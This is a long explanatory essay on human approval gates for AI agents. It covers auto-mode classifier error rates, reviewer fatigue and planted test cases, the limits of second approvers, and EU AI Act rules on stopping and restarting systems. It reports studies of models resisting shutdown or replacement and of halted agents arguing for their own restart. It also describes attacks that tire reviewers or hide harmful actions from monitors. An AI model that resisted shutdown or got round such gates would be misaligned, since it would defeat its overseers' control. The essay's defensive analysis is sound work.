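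Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Most of those approvals may have been correct. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, but they suggest that the same users read some requests much more closely than others.

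Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point stopped prompts from appearing, either by switching off permission checks or by choosing "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same habit behind 80 of 290 user reports about agents and files. Another 31 involved prompts that even an attentive person can't judge well, because they showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

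Anthropic responded by letting an AI decide most requests. In auto mode, Claude Code may read files and edit those inside the current project without asking. An AI classifier decides whether to allow or block nearly every other action. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and its second reasons at more length about whatever the first has flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans.

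Anthropic published these error rates for an earlier version:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real cases in which the agent went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents 810 needless blocks in every 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Because the test included only 52 real cases of that kind, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to, for example because they had approved something similar earlier.

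Ambiguous instructions are much harder for auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 tasks that left the target or the acceptable risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of all actions never reached the classifier, because the agent made its changes by editing project files. Among the actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then, but these results are a good reason not to assume that an error rate from ordinary work will hold for unusual cases, such as a restart after a halt.

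### How often people catch a dangerous command

Testing whether reviewers pay attention requires giving them a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

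Requiring both auto mode and the testers to approve each command would have helped very little, because the testers refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. A human key that performed like this would add almost nothing to a good machine-side check.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Habituation or tiredness could explain the drop but not most of the failure, because 83% of the testers who saw the command early also approved it. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work, not expected anything dangerous, or not cared much because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. The experiment is strong evidence that routine prompts give poor protection when people have little at stake, but weaker evidence about engineers who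 would have to repair the damage.

Anthropic also found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests the same conclusion, although people may choose manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

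People caught a larger share of the problems in the two experiments on AI agents described earlier. But participants in the three studies had to notice very different things, so this doesn't show that one group was more careful than another. One regular user told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Prompts may also fail most often where they matter most. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failures they rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

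### Fewer requests, chosen by risk

The obvious remedy is to ask people less often and only about the riskiest actions. Suppose a company's agents make 50,000 requests a year and one in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who sees every request and catches 30% of the 50 harmful ones will catch 15 and miss 35.

Now suppose that software ranks the requests and sends only the riskiest tenth to the reviewer, and that this tenth contains 90% of the harmful ones. The reviewer gets 5,000 requests, 45 of them harmful. If they now catch 70%, they miss 13 or 14. With the five harmful requests that nobody reviewed, 18 or 19 get through, about half as many as before. The reviewer can also spend five minutes on each request in the time it would take to review all 50,000 at half a minute each, about 417 hours.

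All the improvement comes from the reviewer's better catch rate. If that rate stayed at 30%, 36 or 37 harmful requests would get through, slightly more than before. The change helps only if the reviewer catches more than a third of the harmful requests they see. The luggage game makes a large improvement plausible, because harmful requests would rise from 0.1% to 0.9% of what the reviewer sees.

Fewer prompts don't always make people stricter, though, and they didn't in Yan's experiment. More than a third of the agent's actions in that experiment were overreach, so the rarity of overreach can't have been the main problem. Some participants may not have minded what the agent proposed.

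Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how asking more often could make a system less safe. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests, *C*. After that, the probability of catching a dangerous action at the *ℓ*th request is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (*ℓ* − *C*))

With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th on. Turan used an AI to score 125 agent actions for risk, then tried sending different shares of them to this reviewer. When all the actions were sent, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only the riskiest 64% reduced that to 42%, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review. The result depends on the assumed decline, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers, so the percentages shouldn't guide anyone's settings.

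Asking for approval too rarely can also slow work down. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work during a task, rather than only at the end, cut the time to finish by 13.5%. Most participants preferred it, presumably because a mistake found early spoils less of the work.

### Attackers who cause fatigue

An attacker can also cause fatigue on purpose. In September 2022 an intruder had an Uber contractor's password, but each login also needed approval on the contractor's phone. According to Uber, the intruder kept trying to log in, and the contractor refused the prompts at first but eventually accepted one.

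This kind of attack can work even on someone who never gets tired. If a person has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each prompt, fifty prompts give the attacker a 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> = 64% chance of getting in. Fatigue raises that chance. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action behind fifty harmless ones. A guard that sends 88% of the harmless actions for review tires the reviewer enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. The attack fails when the guard sends only 26%, because the reviewer stays fresh. With enough harmless actions, the attack eventually succeeds against either guard.

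*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect both attacks designed to wear reviewers down and summaries that make a harmful action look benign.

Login systems now commonly use number matching. The login screen shows a short number, and the user has to type it into the app on their phone. Someone who isn't trying to log in has no number to type, so they can't let an attacker in with a reflexive tap. It adds a few seconds to each legitimate login. An attacker can still phone the victim, pretend to be technical support and read out the number, but this is slower and riskier for the attacker.

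A restart gate could borrow this by blocking approval from a notification and requiring the steward to open the incident record and copy a code from it. The gate should also limit repeated requests, for example by rejecting any new request for a restart that a steward has refused until the evidence or the proposed limits change. Otherwise a hurried engineer who means no harm could wear the stewards down by the same method as the Uber intruder.

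### Reversible actions

People need to approve fewer actions if the system can undo its mistakes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) describes Caper, a tool that saves a copy of the agent's workspace, then runs the proposed command in the workspace without an internet connection. Caper reports which files the command changed, which passwords it read and which connections it attempted. An AI approver compares this report with the user's task and either keeps the result or restores the copy.

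Judging a command by its effects works much better than judging it by its text. The same command to clean up and rebuild a program might delete temporary files in one project and all the source code in another. In tests that hid harmful behaviour inside an innocent-looking tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of the six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

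The method needs extra computing and can't undo anything that has left the workspace, such as a sent payment. But a company could let a restarted agent prepare payment files without sending them, then compare the files with the list the stewards approved. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. This would be a poor substitute for approving a payment, because the money would go out whenever nobody was watching.

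Companies may also want to turn repeated approvals into permanent permissions. If a steward has approved the same restart ten times, the software could propose a rule that allows it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and not a real preference, in which case the rule would turn ten careless approvals into a permanent one. Before adopting such a rule, someone should review the ten cases afresh.

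### Planting test cases

Planting fake dangers can make people better at finding real ones. Many countries require airport X-ray systems to insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught each fake. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with students who looked for a T among Ls. One in ten ordinary displays contained a T. When the experiment also included fifty displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, the students found more Ts in the ordinary displays.

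They looked longer before concluding that nothing was there, and false alarms stayed rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier version of this method increased false alarms. That version was the only one of seven remedies in the earlier study that helped, and forcing people to answer more slowly did not.

The planted cases have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues asked people to look for both Ts and Os, planting mostly one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Stewards who practise on forged invoices may therefore get no better at noticing an agent with too many permissions. Catching an easy planted case, such as a command to delete everything, is weak evidence that a steward would catch the subtle failures that worry experienced users most.

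In the illustration, planting about 455 test cases among the company's 50,000 requests would raise the share that deserve refusal from 0.1% to 1% and add less than 1% to the work. The software must make sure that nothing happens if a reviewer approves a test. It should also reveal each test immediately after the decision, before the reviewer acts on it or warns colleagues. People may still start to assume that any strange request is a test, so a refusal should always start an investigation, which can stop once someone confirms that the request was a test.

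Feedback on ordinary requests could make stewards more likely to miss faults. Caruso and colleagues review evidence that people miss more rare targets if they are told after every case whether they were right, probably because they keep hearing that nothing was there. A dashboard that told stewards after each routine restart that all had gone well might have this effect. Feedback on a batch that includes real faults is more promising. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of the silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

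### Written reasons and shorter shifts

Asking reviewers to write down why they approve a request stops them from approving it with a one-second click. At a minute per request, this would take 83 hours a year for the 5,000 riskiest requests and 833 hours for all 50,000. Its main weakness is that reviewers soon paste the same sentence every time. A question with a specific answer, such as "Which permission did the agent misuse, and does this request restore it?", is harder to answer with a stock sentence, because the answer will differ from one halt to the next and the software can check part of it against the request.

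Limiting the number of decisions per shift is the most direct way to reduce workload. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes dividing long or high-stakes oversight among several people and rotating them between tasks. At 50,000 requests over 250 working days, or 200 a day, a limit of fifty each would require four reviewers. Each would see a harmful request only about once a month. The limit would not make harmful requests less rare, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands well before their fiftieth prompt.

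The limit also needs a rule for the fifty-first request. If the software approves it automatically, an attacker only has to use up the first fifty to avoid review. If the request waits until morning, the company loses time. At a restart gate, the agent should stay halted until a rested steward is available.

### When false halts make restarts routine

Serious halts should be rare enough that stewards treat each one as an exceptional event. How rare they are depends mostly on the monitor. Suppose a company runs 200 agents every night, and one agent in 10,000 is dangerous on a given night, which is about seven a year. If the monitor halts 90% of the dangerous agents and 1% of the sound ones, it causes about 730 false halts a year, or two a night. Fewer than one halt in a hundred is then genuine, and approving restarts becomes a nightly chore. The freight driver at Purley dismissed a real stop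 after only two false alarms.

In some cases a less sensitive monitor would make the arrangement safer. If the monitor halts 90% of the dangerous agents and overworked stewards recognise 30% of those halts as genuine, 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the dangerous agents stay halted. Suppose a stricter alarm threshold makes the monitor halt only 60% of the dangerous agents, but just 0.1% of the sound ones. The stewards would then see about 77 halts a year, of which four or five are genuine. If that lets them recognise 70% of the genuine halts, 42% of the dangerous agents stay halted. The benefit again depends on the stewards improving, and the monitor would miss 40% of the dangerous agents instead of 10%. Making the monitor more accurate would be better, if the engineers can do it.

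They need information to do that, so every false halt should have a recorded cause and someone responsible for removing it. A weak alarm could also remove one permission or hold one payment, with a full halt reserved for stronger evidence. The company shouldn't keep the human key in name only while stewards approve everything. If it decides that some agents can safely restart without a person, as many Vault users have decided about their servers, it should say so openly and give those agents fewer permissions.

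Several measurements would show whether fatigue has reached the gate. Each has an innocent explanation too, so it makes sense to read them together.

| Measurement | Possible sign of fatigue | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted requests that stewards refuse | The share falls over a shift or over several months | The newer planted cases are harder |
| Time between opening a request and deciding | A few seconds, however long or unusual the request | The steward had already read the log |
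| Written reasons | The same sentence appears for different incidents | The halts had the same cause |
| Halts that turn out to be false | The share is high and nobody is reducing it | Engineers are still adjusting a new monitor |
| Second halts for the same cause | They become more common soon after approved restarts | The fault is hard to reproduce |

Planted requests are the best of these because someone knows the right answer, but a fairly large number are needed. If a steward refuses 7 out of 10, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. If they refuse 35 out of 50, the range narrows to about 55% to 82%. A company with few real halts would probably have to combine the results of all its stewards. The combined results would be enough to judge the gate, but not any individual steward.

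Asking stewards how confident they feel would help much less, because the programmers who missed silent faults usually felt confident too. It might be better to ask whether they checked more or less thoroughly than usual. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers who caught one silent fault and missed another generally rated their checking as more thorough on the one they caught. If a steward admits to checking less carefully than usual, the company has good reason to ask for another check before the agent starts.

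## Why a second approver may add little

A company that worries about tired or inattentive stewards can require two of them to approve each restart. Suppose each steward misses 20% of unsafe restarts. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 20% of that 20%, or 4%, so the second steward catches four-fifths of the unsafe restarts the first misses. But two stewards who read the same briefing and answer to the same manager will often miss the same faults, which makes the second approval much less useful.

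### What shared mistakes cost

Let *p* be the share of unsafe restarts that each steward misses, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both stewards always miss the same ones. The share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If each steward has a probability *p* = 0.2 of approving an unsafe restart, and their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both approve it is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The second steward then catches only 40% of the unsafe restarts that the first approved, compared with 80% if their decisions were independent.

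A second steward will also refuse some safe restarts. If each steward wrongly refuses 10% of them, and their errors are independent, requiring both signatures blocks 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Correlation between their errors lowers this figure too.

| | Unsafe restarts approved | Safe restarts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One steward | 20% | 10% |
| Two stewards, correlation 0 | 4% | 19% |
| Two stewards, correlation 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
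| Two stewards, correlation 1 | 20% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second steward has the same average effect as someone who judges half the requests independently and copies the first steward's answer on the rest. The correlation for approving unsafe restarts may differ from the correlation for refusing safe ones, though. Two stewards who both trust the engineer's explanation may miss the same faults, yet refuse safe restarts for separate reasons. If the correlation is 0.5 for missed faults and zero for mistaken refusals, the company would approve 12% of unsafe restarts and block 19% of safe ones. The second steward would then prevent half as many unsafe restarts as an independent one would, but block just as many safe ones.

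Stewards may make the same mistake because they took the same training course or asked the same AI assistant to explain the log. They may work for the same employer and both want to meet its deadline. A steward who sees a colleague's signature may assume that the colleague checked everything. A false statement in a shared briefing can mislead every steward, much as the altered web page misled Bybit's signers.

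### When extra people make things worse

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons. A single failure can defeat several safeguards (common-mode error). People may do less when they think others will do the work (social shirking, or diffusion of responsibility). People who feel better protected may also take more risks (overcompensation).

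In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three reasons, including common-mode error. A simulation like this can show that the argument is consistent, but not how often real guards shirk.

One example of diffused responsibility came in 1994, when two American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. In *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, Carroll (2004) explains that the second pilot was supposed to confirm the helicopters' identity independently. He couldn't get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed the other had identified them correctly.

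Moderate shirking can cancel the benefit of a second steward. One attentive steward misses 20% of unsafe restarts. Two stewards whose errors are independent do worse than that if relying on each other raises each one's miss rate above √0.2, or about 45%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to about 31%.

Overcompensation could also hurt the payments company in another way. If managers raise the agent's payment limits because two people now approve every restart, a bad restart will cost more, and the extra losses could outweigh those the second steward prevents.

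### Nurses who check each other's work

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check risky medicines before a patient receives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records to find errors, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

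Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by announcing the dose and asking for agreement. Westbrook and colleagues call this a primed check.

These required checks had no clear benefit. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses. The study included too few independent checks to show whether they would have worked better.

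When the second check was optional, nurses chose to do one for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. They may have asked for help when something looked odd, so the second nurse had a specific doubt to settle. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful to begin with.

Two people can check the right step and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught when they double-checked the medicine, but they caught none of them. In 14 cases, the two nurses discussed the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error.

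Other hospital studies are more favourable to double-checking. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of hospital records, found lower odds of harmful errors with double-checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* associates it with a 30% lower risk of missed doses, but also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to prefer double-checking to single-checking. Most of the studies in that review did not establish whether the checks were independent.

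Working conditions help explain why nurses fall back on primed checks. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded wards and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles. A steward who has to interrupt other work to approve a restart will have some of the same problems.

### Radiologists who read separately

Breast cancer screening offers better evidence for a second opinion. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 mammograms (breast X-rays) from a Dutch screening programme. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's decisions, and either could recall the woman for more tests. A restart gate works in much the same way if either steward's refusal keeps the agent halted.

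The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers found another 82, an increase of 13%, but also recalled 530 more women who turned out not to have cancer. That is about 6.5 needless recalls for each extra cancer, compared with fewer than four for each cancer the first readers found.

The figures also give a rough estimate of the correlation between the readers' mistakes. Including cancers found by other means over the next two years, 866 women had cancer, and the first readers missed 250 of them. Equally good, independent second readers would have caught about 178 of the 250, but the actual second readers caught 82. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.54. The true figure is probably lower, because some of these cancers may not have been visible to anyone at the time of screening. Still, separate reading clearly didn't make the readers' results independent. Both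 radiologists could also see the opinion of the person who had taken the images, which may have led them towards the same answer.

Several things could explain why the second radiologist found more when the second nurse made so little difference. The radiologist started from the original image and recorded a decision without knowing the colleague's, whereas most nurses started from a colleague's answer. The radiologists also read at least 10,000 mammograms a year each, as a main part of their job. Because the two tasks differ in so many ways, comparing them can't show how much of the benefit came from hiding the first decision.

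Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) tested that more directly in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, using records of 1.1 million women in England. The second reader could see the first reader's decision in about two-thirds of cases. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made no difference. Screening also found about the same number of cancers either way, although English centres send disagreements to further readers, which could hide an effect. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch comparison without this extra step, in which screening caught 83% of cancers when decisions were hidden and 76% when they were visible, but hiding them also led to more needless biopsies.

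The English result is mildly reassuring for restart gates, since approving a restart is more like not recalling a woman than like recalling her. In both cases the reviewer lets the usual thing happen. But a radiologist learns very little from seeing that a colleague did not recall a woman, because that is the decision in about 95% of cases. The second steward learns much more about a colleague's opinion from a signature after a serious halt, and is therefore more likely to be influenced by it.

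### Pressure to restart

Stewards who judge separately may still give the same answer if the same people press them. In the payments example, the finance director could phone both stewards at six in the morning. If the head of operations has already signed, a junior steward who refuses is also contradicting a superior.

The complaint that a second review costs too much may be justified. Suppose a halted agent costs the company £5,000 an hour, a second steward needs two hours, and 2% of the restarts the first steward approves are unsafe, each losing £1 million. Leaving needless refusals aside, an independent second steward who catches 80% of the unsafe restarts prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × £1 million = £16,000 per restart, while the delay costs £10,000. If the two stewards' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second steward prevents only £8,000 of losses, and the company would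 do better without the extra review.

However, managers who notice every delay but rarely the losses that refusals prevent are likely to undervalue a second steward who really is independent.

Users who depend on a service add a different kind of pressure. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examined how people reacted when a company changed or withdrew their AI companion. Some looked for technical fixes or moved on, while others grieved much as people do after a death. Many thought of the companion as separate from the company that ran it, so they could believe the companion was unharmed and the company was holding it back. They could see a safety halt the same way, and the company would probably hear more often from grieving users than from those who had moved on.

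Kim (2026), in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, introduced the term "reactivation resistance" for people's ability to keep a system off once they can shut it down. Kim argues that work on shutdown has focused on whether people can stop a system and neglected whether they can keep it off as institutional, social and psychological pressure builds. In Kim's account, people grow attached to AI systems through habitual use, so those who work with a system every day will have the most difficulty keeping it off.

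Kim's idea about attachment is useful, but the evidence for it is still indirect. Kim cites a survey of 301 American adults and a longer study of 234 students in Singapore, in which habitual use predicted growing attachment. Neither study measured whether attached people were more willing to restart a system that might be dangerous. Kim's main example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic's refusal, a presidential ban and a military transition order came within nine days, yet the military continued to use AI by switching to another provider. That dispute was about the terms of use, and replacing a supplier differs from restarting a faulty system. If Kim is right about attachment, though, at least one steward should not use the agent in their own work.

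Outside pressure doesn't always favour a restart. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, while President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### The halted system as its own advocate

A halted agent that can still write messages may argue for its own restart. The payments agent might warn that suppliers will charge late fees and that nobody else knows which invoices it has processed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) gives examples of how practical objections, such as the risk of a transition or the loss of institutional memory, can be used to resist a shutdown. Such objections are hard to dismiss because a careful human colleague might raise the same ones.

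Even a crude appeal from a machine can make people reluctant to switch it off. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, had 85 people, nearly all students, do two short tasks with a small humanoid robot and then told them they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot said, "Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared. Thirteen of these people left it on, compared with one of the other 42. Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of ten seconds after an objection and five without one. Some participants said they felt sorry for the robot, while others were curious about what it would do next. Nobody had a reason to think the robot was dangerous, so the study is weak evidence of how stewards would react to a serious alarm.

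AI models can also judge a case differently when told that their own replacement is at stake. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement, with the same performance figures both times. Thirteen models changed their answers to favour their own role in more than 40% of cases. As the system in use, they brought up switching costs that the scenario didn't mention, and as the replacement they dismissed the same costs.

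Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in only 3.5% of cases. But in a further test with real performance figures, it often agreed to be replaced by models with worse scores, so its consistency may partly reflect a tendency to accept replacement. A halted agent that always recommended staying off would be no more informative than one that always asked to restart.

Experiments on shutdown have had mixed results. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models, partway through a set of maths problems, that continuing would shut them down. Three models avoided the shutdown in roughly nine runs out of ten. Clearer instructions greatly reduced avoidance, and researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated it in the three models they tested by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad considers these results weak evidence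 about dangerous situations, because the models had a task to finish and nothing harmful depended on it.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models 63,000 times by inserting a request to stop into records of programming work. When the models could check whether the request was genuine, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of work, and sometimes carried on even after confirming that it was genuine. The reasons they gave included unfinished work. Most models complied less often when they had no way to check who had sent the request.

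*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) points out that choosing to continue in a test like this doesn't prove that a model has a motive to survive. Stewards don't need to settle whether it does, because an agent that argues for a restart only to finish payments may still leave out the best reasons for keeping it off.

The gate could therefore limit the agent to a form for reporting facts that engineers can check, such as which payments it had half completed, with no space for a recommendation. If the stewards want an AI's opinion, they could use Migliarini and colleagues' method of presenting the same facts twice, once as the adviser's own case and once as another system's. If the advice changes, they should ignore it. Consistent advice could still be biased, because researchers have also reported models acting to preserve other models.

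### Making a second vote count

If stewards already record a provisional vote before they see the state check, the simplest remedy is to hide each vote from the other stewards until everyone has voted. They could then discuss the case before giving their final signatures. Facts should still circulate before the vote. If a supplier has reported a hacked email account, every steward should know, but they don't need to know which colleague favours a restart. The gate should also record when a steward changes a refusal to an approval and why. If nearly every refusal becomes an approval during discussion, the stewards who refused are probably giving in to pressure.

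Hidden votes won't help if everyone has read the same mistaken briefing, so the stewards also need different evidence. One could read the agent's log while another starts with the bank's records, since a log can be incomplete. One of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. But a fault may be visible only to someone who compares both records, so each steward should see the other evidence after the first vote.

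A company could also name one steward to argue against each restart. This gives a junior person permission to object and requires somebody to look for faults. But colleagues may discount objections they know are part of the job, and the dissenter may end up repeating a few standard doubts. The role would probably work better if the dissenter had a task with a checkable result, such as finding an input that makes the repaired agent misbehave. The role should rotate so that nobody becomes known for always saying no.

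Stewards will use these arrangements honestly only if refusing is safe for them. Their pay shouldn't depend on how long the agent runs, and a manager shouldn't be able to replace a steward during a decision. Keeping votes confidential from managers offers limited protection, because with only two or three stewards, managers can easily guess who refused.

Companies do sometimes act on objections. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) describes how OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about the model's behaviour. But this decision was about a release, not a restart, and the company was already under public pressure to slow down. A more informative case would show what happens to a lone objector when everyone outside the company wants the system back.

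A company can test whether these measures have made its stewards more independent. Suppose two stewards separately judge 100 planted requests that they should refuse. Each misses 20, and 12 of those are the same. The correlation is then

*ρ* = (0.12 − 0.2²) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

Two stewards whose errors were independent would share only about four misses. If the two still share a dozen after voting separately on different evidence, the company should probably replace one of them with someone from another team. If it can't find anyone suitable, it may do better to drop the second signature and spend the time testing the repair.

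## What the law says about stopping, resuming and human review

AI laws mostly cover how to stop a system. They contain very little about who may restart it, and even less about whether the person who approves the restart should be held responsible for the result. The European Union's AI Act is among the most detailed of these laws, but its human oversight rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

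### The EU AI Act

The oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets credit, and AI that keeps people safe in regulated products such as lifts. An agent that only pays suppliers is probably in neither group, so hiring software is a better example.

Suppose an employer discovers that its hiring software has been rejecting nearly every applicant over fifty. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires the company that supplied the software (the provider) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A recruiter could therefore reinstate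 one applicant or stop the software altogether.

*Article 26*, on the same European Commission site, requires the employer (the deployer) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also suspend use and promptly inform the provider and the national authority if it has reason to think that the software may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions.

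Article 26 has no rule for ending the suspension. The employer has to inform the authority but doesn't have to wait for an answer, prove that the fault is gone or get anyone else's consent. It couldn't lawfully restart software that it still had reason to think dangerous, because the duty to suspend would apply again, but it decides for itself whether the danger has passed. The manager who suspended the software could apparently restart it the next day after the provider called to say it was safe.

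National authorities can order companies to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and an order to correct it would in practice make the correction a condition for its return. However, Perez finds that no public authority can use the stop control that Article 14 requires. The Act also does not specify who within a company may order a halt, or on what evidence.

The EU AI Act contains a two-person rule, but it covers identifying people rather than restarting systems. When AI identifies someone at a distance, for example by matching a face on camera to a database, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is close to a restart gate with two stewards, since action requires both a match from the machine and the agreement of both people. Separate verification is important because the nurses' shared checks achieved so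 little. But EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do some of the worst harm.

Under Article 26, police who use AI to search recorded material for a particular suspect must also ask a judge or an administrative authority for permission, either beforehand or within 48 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. They do not need permission when first identifying a possible suspect from verifiable facts about the crime. Unlike the rule on suspension, this rule names an outside decision-maker, a deadline and the consequence of a refusal. A restart gate could copy most of this rule, but not the option of acting first and asking for permission within 48 hours.

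None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply to the listed uses, such as hiring, from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers rushed to make the change before the old deadline and finished six days early.

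Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 26 might therefore never require a private employer that installs hiring software in November 2027 to suspend it. A thorough repair could count as a significant change and end the exemption, which gives owners of older systems a small reason to prefer a superficial repair.

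The amended Act has the Commission write guidelines on applying both articles, and these could specify who may end a suspension. They will also have to deal with the lack of clear standards for when oversight is effective and when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough, a harder problem raised in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Without such standards, a company could satisfy Article 14 on paper with overseers who would miss most faults.

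### What stops harmful AI systems in practice

Perez's finding that about 80% of incidents involved no stop comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harm. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each classified 1,400 cases separately, using the same fixed definitions. Perez then removed 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, and found no stop in 972 of the remaining 1,213.

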